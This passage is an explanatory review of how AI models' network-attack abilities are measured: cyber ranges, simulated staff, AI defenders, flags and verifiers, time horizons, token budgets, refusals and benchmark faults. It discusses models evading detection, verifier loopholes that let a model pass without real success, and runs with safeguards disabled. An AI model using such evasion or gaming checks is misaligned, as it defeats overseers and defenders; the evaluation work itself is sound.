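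Larger networks reduced success by a smaller amount. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, and the other models also lost around ten percentage points. Median time rose by between 71% and 84%. On the largest networks, the median runs of Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted about an hour, so some of them may have failed because time ran out. The time limit can't explain the whole effect, because GPT-5.6-Luna's median run lasted only 35 minutes and its success rate fell by a similar amount. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of size only in the easiest setting, and it would probably be larger if the models had to find the targets themselves.

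These differences are less certain than 1,148 ranges might suggest, because the four sizes of each attack path share the same three flaws. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the 287 paths as the independent units. Their deliberately cautious method gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points for each success rate and 16 for a difference between two rates on the same paths. By that standard, Kimi-K3's 32-point lead over GPT-5.6-Luna is clearly established, but the effect of size and the gaps between models ranked next to each other are not. The effect of size is still probably real, since all four models did worse with every increase in size.

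Unlike AISI's three ranges, RangeBench is large enough to compare the effects of depth, information and size. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so their results provide little evidence about the best attackers.

### What the solving agent leaves out

RangeFactory keeps a range only if an AI agent has completed it, so a later model's failure can't be due to a missing attack path. The rule also removes every range the agent couldn't complete, whether the path was broken or just difficult.

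Two sets of results give very different impressions of how many good ranges this removes. In the sample of 200, the agent that examined failures attributed 24 to incompatible components and 77 to mistakes by the attacker. Retries fixed 31 of the 77. If the diagnoses were right, the other 46 ranges may have had a workable path. That is about two thirds of the 70 ranges that deployed correctly but had no completed attack. But when Jiang and colleagues gave Kimi-K3 a sample of 150 rejected ranges, with the same instructions and budget, it completed only 12, or 8%.

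The 8% figure is more reliable because it is based on completed attacks rather than an AI agent's opinion of why another agent failed. It is still a minimum, because Kimi-K3 had the same one-hour limit as DeepSeek's model and may fail at the same things. A stronger model could well complete more of the remaining 138. The ranges that RangeFactory wrongly rejects are also likely to be harder than the ones it keeps, which would make RangeBench scores somewhat too high.

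The benchmark is still hard despite this bias. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had completed all 1,148 ranges when given the attack records, but it completed only 36.2% without them in the easiest setting. Most of the difficulty seems to come from working out the exploits, and the selection doesn't remove that difficulty.

A model might have an advantage on ranges it selected itself. Jiang and colleagues argue that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which selected the ranges, had no trivial advantage of this kind because it finished third of four. Any advantage was too small to put it ahead of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have scored lower on ranges selected by another model. Accepting a range when any of several models completes it would reduce this problem but require more runs.

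The selection also limits how long the benchmark can stay useful. A mid-2026 model can solve every range when given instructions, so a model that can produce such instructions itself should be able to solve nearly all of them. Harder ranges would need a stronger solver or longer paths.

### Three hops through public flaws

All the published paths are straight lines of three hosts. A model may waste time on background machines, but the designers don't give it a choice between workable routes that take different amounts of effort, as Irregular's attack trees do. Jiang and colleagues say that the format could represent branching paths, but they haven't tested any. They also don't rule out unintended routes through a range, since completing one attack shows that a path exists but doesn't rule out others.

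Every vulnerability is public, and some date back to 2010. Attackers have exploited many such flaws. Acosta and colleagues, who also drew on Vulhub, matched 242 images to CVE numbers and found that 97 had flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Memorisation is a concern, as it was for the Equifax network, and RangeBench's easiest setting even gives models the CVE numbers. Success shows that a model can apply and combine known attacks, but it is not direct evidence that the model can do the kind of original research AISI saw on Zero Energy.

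The ranges consist of Linux containers, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim to cover Windows domains or cloud accounts. *AEGIS* (2026) describes the office part of a network from a large cyber-defence exercise, where 37 of the 46 machines ran Windows. RangeFactory's approach could in principle extend to such networks, since agents can also test what an attacker gains on a Windows machine. But each range would need virtual machines and take more resources to validate. Many attacks on Windows networks also exploit careless permissions and reused passwords, which have no CVE number and no ready-made package to download.

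## Background machines, simulated users and defenders

A bare cyber range contains only the machines needed for a working attack path. It has no users sending email or opening files, so almost all the traffic comes from the attacker. It also has no software to raise alarms and no defenders to respond.

An attack is easier without background machines, because whatever the attacker finds is probably useful, and without alarms or defenders, because the attacker can keep trying things at no risk. The absence of staff can make an attack easier or harder. Real employees reuse passwords, leave documents in shared folders and open attachments, so a range without them may be harder to attack than a real company. Their ordinary activity also helps hide an intruder. If a range has alarms but no users, the attacker causes nearly every alarm, which makes detection much too easy.

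The background also has to be coherent across the network. Ghanem gives the example of a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is organised. Such connections are hard to produce with software that assembles ranges from interchangeable parts, because somebody has to plan the contents of the whole network together.

### Decoys and defences in AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange, which Fudan University published in June 2026, has more background machines than most ranges for language models. Only 43 of its 156 internal hosts lie on an attack path, and the other 113 are decoys that run ordinary or supporting services. Each of the eight networks has 15 to 23 hosts, of which three to six are on the path. Only a few machines connect one subnet to another, so an attacker can't scan the whole network from the start.

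Some of the networks also have defences. Security software blocks or removes suspicious programs. Honeypots, fake services set up to attract intruders, reveal anyone who probes them. Some hosts restart periodically, so the attacker needs a way to get back in. In selected networks, an AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans.

Liu and colleagues gave six models three attempts at each network, with three levels of information. The first three columns of results are averages over the attempts. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded.

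| Model | Address only | Plus a network map | Plus flaws and other hints | Address only, any of three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% | 12.2% |

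The map hardly helped any of the models. It shows which machines exist but not which are worth attacking, whereas the more concrete hints also reveal where the weaknesses are. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that models in the failed runs spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. An experienced human tester would have ranked the hosts by how promising they looked. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decoys, though, because the concrete hints also make each attack easier. RangeBench varies the number of background machines separately, and models did around ten percentage points worse on a larger network even when they knew their targets.

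The four models in the middle of the table are too close to rank. Their averages differ by less than four points, while each gains about seven or eight points when a success in any of three attempts counts. Results also varied a lot between networks. The best models took over nearly all of some networks but never got past the entry point in others.

All the models were noisy, repeatedly triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs, even in runs where they kept their access despite the security software. A security team on duty might have stopped some of these attacks early. Liu and colleagues don't report results for the same network with its defences on and off, so it is unclear how much the defences lowered the scores.

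### How simulated staff work

Scripts imitated managers and programmers in the DARPA evaluations of the 1990s, and many simulated users still follow scripts. GHOSTS, an open-source tool from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, runs a program on each workstation that plays a character, such as an office administrator. The character follows a timeline, browsing websites, writing documents, running commands and emailing other characters, with idle periods in between.

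In *GHOSTS in the Machine*, Updyke, Dobson and colleagues (2018) explain that their GHOSTS software operates the real browser installed on the machine. Sending web requests directly would be simpler, but they expected experienced players to notice such shortcuts. GHOSTS also tracks what each simulated character could plausibly know at any time. Some characters can be hostile, but the same software runs all of them, so a player can't identify an enemy just by finding GHOSTS on a machine.

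Other tools try to make the behaviour less repetitive. *D2U*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, learns from records of which applications real people used and in what order, then generates new sequences with similar patterns. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes *Droids*, which gives each user a profile and varies the timing at random. *Droids* builds slow, quiet attacks from the same components as ordinary work, so a detector can't rely on differences between two traffic generators, as some detectors did with the DARPA data.

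Language models can supply the content for simulated users. Dey, Costé and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*, used an external program to operate each workstation and text-generating models to help prepare believable conversations and documents for a whole organisation. This could provide some of the coherence that Ghanem finds missing from generated ranges. In *Simulating Web User Behavior Using LLM Driven Browser Automation*, GPT-4.1 turns a plain-language description of a user's work into a script that a conventional program runs in a browser. The example user operates an alarm system. An evaluator can replay the same script in every run. A model making decisions live could respond to events, but its runs would be harder to compare.

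Some simulated users can also be deceived. The industrial test network in *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) uses GHOSTS to simulate five roles, including two victims who might click on a phishing link. *ACTING* (2026) describes simulated users whose response to deception depends on a profile, such as basic or advanced computer skills. Tests of language models have made little use of such users. In AISI's ranges, as Ghanem described them in 2025, the attacker started with access, so a model did not have to trick an employee.

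### Evidence that the users are realistic

The evidence that GHOSTS makes exercises more realistic is weak. Updyke and colleagues used it in three US military exercises in 2017 and 2018, with more than 100 simulated characters. Participants gave the exercises high marks for realism, but only 22 of the 62 answered the survey. They rated the exercise as a whole rather than GHOSTS itself, and there was no comparison exercise without GHOSTS. Simulated activity was too high in the first week, and the organisers reduced it partly because of participants' comments.

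According to the Software Engineering Institute's *The GHOSTS NPC Framework*, the test of a simulated user has always been whether the screen looks right to someone watching over the user's shoulder. That test makes sense for training people, but intruders and detection programs mostly work with files, accounts and network traffic, which can look wrong even when the screen looks right.

Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025), in *PHASE*, found no standard way to measure how human a simulated user looks, so they trained a classifier on network logs from three university terms. It distinguished desktops and laptops from devices such as printers, thermostats and servers with at least 93.9% accuracy. They then ran MITRE's simulated user, which several large research projects have used, on 14 virtual machines.

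The simulated user's average score was between 0.24 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 (not human) to 1 (human), depending on which term's data the classifier was trained on. Its machines exchanged too little data when real users were busy. When Lamp and colleagues added an hour's break after a random number of tasks, the score rose with all three versions of the classifier.

These scores may exaggerate how unrealistic the behaviour was, because the simulated users ran on virtual machines with a server edition of Linux, and the classifier had learned to label servers and some virtual machines as non-human. The breaks did affect the scores, so behaviour matters too. However, if a simulated user is adjusted until one classifier labels it human, another classifier could still label it non-human.

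### What ordinary activity does to a defender

Simulated staff can change a result even if they don't behave exactly like people. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 37 virtual machines with and without simulated staff who exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites. With no attacker present, the staff raised the average rate of false alerts for each type of attack step from 1.7% to 3.3% per time step.

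The attacker was a conventional program, not a language model, and each run lasted two hours. In one version it took a narrow route towards a payroll server, and in the other it explored widely. The defender could switch a machine off or disconnect it from other parts of the network. It received a penalty for either action, because staff lose the use of the machine, and for every machine the attacker controlled. The table gives the average total penalty, so lower is better.

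| Defender | Narrow attack, no staff | Narrow attack, staff | Wide attack, no staff | Wide attack, staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| AI trained without errors in its alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| AI trained with some errors in its alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
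| Five people | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

Against the narrow attack, adding staff raised the automated defenders' costs by 80% to 109%, mostly because they shut down machines in response to false alarms. Costs rose much less against the wide attack, probably because the attacker's own scanning was already causing alerts on the staff's machines. A test without staff would have made all three automated defenders look considerably better than they were.

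Against the narrow attack, doing nothing cost less than any automated defence and about as much as human defence. Human defenders did far better than every alternative against the wide attack. Their averages are rough because only three people faced the narrow attack and two faced the wide one, but the gap in the wide attack is too large to dismiss. An outside party set the value of each machine, and a different valuation could change which defender does best.

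The defenders would have ranked very differently if only the machines lost to the attacker were counted. The AI trained on error-free alerts lost less to the attacker than the other automated defenders did, but its total losses were the highest because it disabled so much of the network.

### Ranges that respond during the attack

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack networks defended by either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller language model that an organisation can run on its own computers. The defender read logs and could add firewall rules, stop programs, change passwords, isolate machines or set up decoy services. The researchers also ran each network without a defender to measure the difference it made.

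They began with two networks from MHBench and a one-hour limit. With no defender, the attacker captured all six flags on a six-machine version of the Equifax network and 20 of 30 on a company network with 30 machines. One defender on a single machine helped only a little. The attacker still captured four flags on the small network and between 18 and 21 on the large one, because it could usually use a similar, undefended machine instead.

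The attacker captured no flags on either network when there was a defender on every machine or one defender in charge of all of them. But on the large network, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable. A real company would have lost the use of its servers, and a cost measure like Nyberg's would have penalised this heavily. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted only the flags, so their "complete prevention" is poor evidence that the defenders could protect a working business.

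The researchers then used two private ranges from the company CYBER RANGES, which runs exercises for governments and armed forces. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a description of the network and administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to discover the network itself.

| Network | Defender | First detection | Contained | Hosts the attacker controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
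| One company | None | – | – | 11 of 13 |
| One company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | No | 6 of 13 |
| One company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | No | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | None | – | – | 16, with control of both organisations |
| Two organisations | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 16 minutes later | None |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | Never | No | None |

At the single company, Opus 4.6 changed passwords throughout the Windows network, and the attack took about 12 hours instead of four. But Opus 4.6 left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker eventually took control of the Windows domain. The smaller model noticed the attacker much sooner and removed malware from an earlier break-in. But it didn't change the passwords that mattered, and it locked itself out in the fourth hour.

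On the network of two organisations, Opus 4.6 found the attacker through the monitoring system and blocked it. The smaller model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the organisations' firewalls, and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker failed anyway, mainly because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place before the defender started.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction in attacker success to between 0% and 55%. That range excludes the results for defenders on single machines and the smaller model's loss at the company. They also ran each combination of network and defender only once. The attacker needed five sessions and about 48 hours to take over the two organisations when they had no defender, but the defended runs ended within seven hours because the attacker had stopped making progress. In one undefended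 session of about four hours, the attacker took over three hosts. The defenders may well have helped, but much of the difference could be due to the shorter time or chance.

### Why defenders are hard to standardise

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that dynamic ranges will remain useful for longer because better models will improve defence as well as attack. This may keep scores from reaching 100%, but each score then measures an attacker against a particular defender. If both improve equally, the score stays the same, and evaluators can't see the progress in attack that they want to measure. Keeping an old defender makes new attackers comparable with earlier ones, but the range can then become too easy, like any other.

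A defender also adds variance. A model's attempts already differ a lot on a network that never changes. When a second model reacts to the first, an early difference can affect everything that follows, so evaluators need more runs to get a reliable average. Nyberg and colleagues collected 134 two-hour runs, each from the same saved state, with half an hour for the network to settle. Together, the runs and settling time add up to two weeks for one network and a scripted attacker that needs little compute. The attacker's strategy affected the results more than the staff or small changes to the network.

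The defender's skill also affects the attack score, so a low score can mean a weak attacker or a strong defender. That skill depends partly on preparation. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote their instructions for Opus 4.6 and didn't adapt them for alias2-mini, which may explain some of the smaller model's mistakes. The head start and the administrators' passwords also favoured the defender, although real defenders usually know their own network better than an intruder. In Nyberg's small sample, human defenders were better judges of false alarms, but they are expensive and would remember an attack if they faced it again.

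### Measuring detection as well as success

An evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by recording alarms without letting anyone respond to them. The attack then continues as it would have without monitoring, and the evaluator can see afterwards when a security team would have had its first warning. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) records the time from the attacker's first observable action to the first detection, along with what revealed the attacker, such as a network scan or an unusual login. The same measure would work here, although the defenders in that paper do respond.

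Detection time can mislead on its own. At the single company, the defender that noticed the attacker sooner lost more machines. A rule that flags everything would detect every attack immediately, so the number of false alarms matters as much here as it did in the DARPA evaluations. Counting them is only meaningful if the range has staff whose ordinary work can set off alarms. It also helps to know how far the attacker had got by the first detection, because a warning is of little use once the data has been taken.

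Detection is worth measuring because skill at attacking and skill at staying hidden can develop separately. On Irregular's small tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra was far better at attacking networks than at evading detection. A range that records only success can't distinguish a model that takes over a network quietly from one that sets off thousands of alarms. Ghanem thinks the first thing to check when evaluating these risks is probably whether a model can avoid being caught by monitoring.

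Opus 4.6 was noisy even though Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had told it to be stealthy. On the two-organisation network, the monitoring system logged 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a realistic attacker. Later models may be quieter, especially if their developers or users give them an incentive to avoid detection.

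Stealth matters less at companies where nobody reads the alerts, because a noisy attack can succeed there as easily as a quiet one. Counting every detected attack as a failure would underestimate the danger to these companies, so it is better to report success and detection separately.

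## Checking success and scoring partial progress

A verifier is only as good as the evidence it checks, which should be very hard to produce without a real compromise.

### Flags, random strings and markers

A flag is the simplest such evidence, but it works only if the model can't guess it and can't read it without the access being tested. For this reason, the secret on Zero Energy belonged to the main administrator account. A correct flag shows that the model obtained the string, but not how.

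AgentCyberRange checks for effects instead. For web applications, the model submits a working demonstration of each flaw, and each type of flaw has its own test. For a database flaw, the demonstration has to reveal a random string. This is stronger evidence than a table name, which a model might guess if it knows the application. For a flaw that lets outsiders make the server send requests, the server has to contact a machine the evaluators set up to listen for it.

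On AgentCyberRange's networks, the model is told to leave the marker files itself, and the verifier periodically checks the hosts for them. A marker in the temporary folder shows only ordinary access, while one in the administrator-only folder shows full control.

Evaluators can also use evidence that doesn't depend on the model following such instructions. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen checked each model's progress against network traffic, security logs, intrusion sensors and the attack transcript. A model that doesn't leave a marker still gets credit, but someone has to decide which log entries prove which kind of access.

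### False passes and false failures

A false pass gives a model credit for something it didn't do. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark, CVE-Bench, checks only the effect of an attack. If several pages of an application expose the database, the effect doesn't show which page the model used, so the verifier may credit the model with exploiting the wrong flaw. CAGE, the software that runs AgentCyberRange, also compares the web address in the model's demonstration with the address of the known flaw.

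A marker in a host's temporary folder may not prove that the attacker can run programs there, since a flaw that only lets an attacker write files could be enough to place it. A model might also produce genuine evidence by breaking the rules, for example by reaching a host through the software that runs the containers, which AgentCyberRange forbids.

Stricter checks cause more false failures, in which a model gets no credit for a real success. For example, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image generators and similar tools. The flaw let an attacker write files outside the intended folder, but it didn't count towards the score because it wasn't among the benchmark's 110 vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues confirmed such findings by hand and reported them separately. They acknowledge that their verifiers may also miss partial progress and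 valid alternative routes.

For a company deciding whether to release a model, false failures are probably the more dangerous error, because they make the model look less capable than it is.

### Full solves, milestones and stages

A full solve is easy to interpret, but a score based only on full solves doesn't show how far a model got before failing. A model that never gets past the first host and a model that always fails at the last one both score zero.

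Milestones distinguish these two models by giving credit for intermediate objectives, such as the 32 steps of The Last Ones or the three hosts in each RangeBench network. But an average of 22 steps out of 32 could come from a model that stalls at step 22 in every run, or from one that finishes half its runs and stops at step 12 in the rest. Evaluators should therefore report how often the model completes the whole attack alongside the average.

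Milestones are also based on the designers' route, so a model that finds a shortcut may reach the objective without passing some of them.

Knowing the scoring rule can change a model's behaviour. According to AgentCyberRange's instructions, ordinary access to many hosts usually earns a higher score than full control of one. An intruder who wants a particular database might instead concentrate on fully controlling one host, so the score is better evidence of how widely a model can spread than of how well it can pursue one target.

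Booz Allen scores progress through seven stages, from studying the network to controlling the whole Windows domain. It tests each model with and without a stolen login. It then averages this attack score with a separate score for finding flaws in compiled software.

| Model | Finding flaws | Network attack | Combined score | Furthest stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Control of the domain |
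| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | 23 | Lateral movement |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | 17 | Initial access |

Muse Spark and Kimi K3 have the same combined score, but only Muse Spark ever took control of the domain. The two DeepSeek models have the same attack score, even though one got much further. The attack score probably reflects how reliably a model reached each stage over repeated runs, while the last column gives its best result. The best result may matter more to a defender, since an attacker can try again.

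### Time horizons

A time horizon summarizes a model's results on many tasks as the length of task at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, where length is the time human experts take. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's suite and the model had 2.5 million tokens per task.

The method comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and it borrows from the theory of exam design. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, gives the formula:

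P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. METR uses the logarithm of the human completion time as the difficulty. The evaluator fits the curve to a model's successes and failures, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate.

Suppose that a is 1 and the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, which means odds of 4 to 1. The odds are then inversely proportional to task length, so the model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is one hour at a success rate of 80% and four hours at 50%, so a reported horizon means little unless the success rate is given too.

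A model's measured time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, while AISI's figure for Sonnet 4.5, which was released a few months later, was 16 minutes at the stricter 80% success rate. Much of this difference probably comes from the methods. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls. For the hardest set of tasks, the human times came from the first team to solve each one in a competition. If that team took one hour and a typical expert would take five, the task counts as a one-hour task, and the model's horizon looks shorter. Peters agreed that using the first team's times could have lowered the results significantly.

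The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a later Lyptus Research study involving ten security professionals. The study estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours with two million tokens.

Long horizons are the least certain because they rest on few tasks. In May 2026, AISI's suite had six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. The curve can't show where a model's success begins to fall unless the suite has tasks long enough for the model to fail. The tasks are also small and self-contained, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can carry out any eight-hour attack on a company.

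### SOLVE+ and difficulty for people

Irregular's scoring system SOLVE+ rates how hard a scenario would be for human experts. The designers assign the score before testing any model, and a model's success rate has no effect on it.

According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the designers divide a scenario into steps and rate each step from 0 to 10 on five capabilities: finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits, gathering intelligence, avoiding detection and deceiving people. Planning is a sixth capability, with one rating for the whole scenario. If a step's ratings are c₁ to cₙ, its score is:

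ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

The hardest capability contributes most to this score. A step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2. If both ratings were 3.0, it would score 3.7. The formula subtracts n − 1 so that capabilities rated zero add nothing. Irregular then uses the same formula to combine the step scores into a scenario score, and adds one fifth of the planning rating.

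Irregular applied the system to a ten-step scenario that MITRE based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, so each step alone would count as Easy (below 4). The whole scenario scored 5.4, which is Medium. Planning contributed about 0.8, and the ten steps together contributed the rest.

A long chain of easy steps should score higher than any one of them, but the total also depends on how finely the designers divide the scenario. If they replace one step rated 3.0 with two steps each rated 3.0, the combined score rises to 3.7. Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective and uses written guidelines and peer review to make the ratings more consistent. It also reports the score of each step, because two scenarios can have the same total for very different reasons.

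A greater problem is that a task may not be equally hard for people and models. In the example above, the need to avoid detection adds only 0.2 to the difficulty of the exploit. GPT-6 Astra was much worse at evasion than at exploitation on Irregular's small tasks, so stealth could add much more difficulty for that model than SOLVE+ implies.

### How the token budget changes the score

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with Irregular, reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, another 25 points would require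 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion.

About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when it raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. The longer runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026), a wider study, reached a similar conclusion by plotting success against tokens used. One long run provides a result for every smaller budget. For example, a run that succeeds after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at 10 million and a success at 20 million. On 71 of AISI's small cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million.

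McFadyen and colleagues count a model as "still improving" if its score rose by about 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget. This threshold is low, since with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes would meet it. The scores had therefore not completely levelled off, but a larger budget might add very little for some of the models.

On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the skill to go further, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. AISI had found in April that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues used the newer version of the model, which completed more of the attack and so had less room to improve.

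Small token budgets affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, and that no model had completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who split 100 million tokens into ten equal attempts would therefore probably have seen no full solves, even from a model that could finish in one long attempt.

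Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million also increased the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the larger budget. A horizon that doubled every five months at the small budget would double about every three months at the larger one.

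Irregular proposes choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $10 each produce four successes, and ten at $30 each produce five. The cost per success rises from $25 to $60, because spending triples but adds only one success. The smaller budget is better value, but the larger one gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve.

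### How the harness changes the score

Booz Allen's ranking measures what models can do without much help. Each model controlled an attacking machine by issuing one command at a time, with no menu of tools or supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, compared with 80 for Claude Mythos.

*Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet, ranked 15th, matched the leader, Mythos, once Sonnet had a harness, but Booz Allen says only that Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos. Mythos had no harness in the ranking and might have improved with one, so the comparison is also uneven. The evidence comes from one consultancy, which has a commercial interest in persuading organisations to test and defend against complete AI systems. But Singer and colleagues also found a very large effect with their toolkit, Incalmo.

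A specialised harness doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues tried PentestGPT-V2, a harness built for security testing, on AgentCyberRange tasks that every other system had failed. It failed them too, because it didn't search compromised machines thoroughly for login details and other useful information.

In AgentCyberRange's main comparison, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and Kimi-2.6 in Kimi Code, so the ranking compares combinations of model and harness. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness for all the models in their main experiment, which makes the comparison more even. They acknowledge that a harness tailored to a particular task could change the results substantially.

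### What to do with refusals

Excluding refusals, as Liu and colleagues did for Opus 4.7, can change a score a lot. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 24 runs and succeeds in 6 of the others. Its success rate is 50% if the evaluator excludes refusals and 25% if they count as failures.

If a model refuses mostly on difficult targets, excluding refusals from the success rate leaves an easier set of runs, so the rate overestimates the model's skill on the whole test. Reporting successes, failures and refusals separately lets readers calculate the rate with or without refusals and see how much the choice matters.

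Refusals can also depend on the instructions or the model version. In Booz Allen's tests, OpenAI's general model refused an attack when the instructions required stealth, but a version tuned for security work carried out the same task. AISI largely avoided refusals on Zero Energy by testing models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

### How much a few runs can show

When Liu and colleagues ran each model three times on their networks, Claude Opus 4.7 tied for fourth on the first attempt but came second on the average of all three. On the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 31 vulnerabilities over three attempts, but it found 14 of them each in only one attempt, so a single run would have missed many of them.

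Even a perfect record leaves some uncertainty about a model's true success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, solved the Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of 12 successes is p¹², which is below 5% when p is below 0.05^(1/12), or about 0.78. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the model's success rate is therefore about 78%.

The same method gives much lower bounds for results with failures.

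| Result | Observed success rate | One-sided 95% lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 100% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs | 100% | 76% |
| The same runs, counting the interrupted one as a failure: 11 of 12 | 92% | 66% |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones: 6 of 10 | 60% | 30% |
| Earlier Mythos Preview on The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | 30% | 9% |

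The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, but its true success rate could be well below one half. The result is also weak evidence that it is better than the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in some attempts, which the earlier one never did, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

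Raising the lower bound to 95% would take 59 successful runs in a row, or about $10,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

But these bounds apply only to repeated runs on the same range, with the same model, harness and budget. All 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs faced the same network and the same misconfigured router, so a thousand more wouldn't measure its success rate on other networks. If the model had instead taken over 12 randomly chosen company networks in one attempt each, the 78% bound would apply to its success rate across the group of companies they were chosen from.

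## Faults, shortcuts and ageing

Running a model more times reduces the effect of luck but does not correct faults in the environment. If a task is impossible, or its verifier accepts the wrong evidence, the same error affects every run.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding such faults. Its two main requirements are that a model should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the skill the test is meant to measure, and that the verifier should report a success if and only if the model completed the task. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular tests of AI agents, most of them unrelated to hacking. Seven had faulty tasks and seven had faulty scoring.

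### Wrong passes and impossible tasks

The researchers also used the checklist to correct their own benchmark, CVE-Bench, which covers 40 known flaws in real web applications. In nine of its tasks, an attacker can read a database indirectly by making it pause under certain conditions and timing the responses. The verifier only checked whether a pause command appeared in the database's log. The log records the command even if the database never runs it, so a model could pass without learning anything from the database.

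In *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang), the model must now retrieve data from a particular column. Success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points after the change. Nine of 40 tasks can account for at most 22.5 points of the overall score, so the 32.5-point drop must have been measured on a smaller set of tasks.

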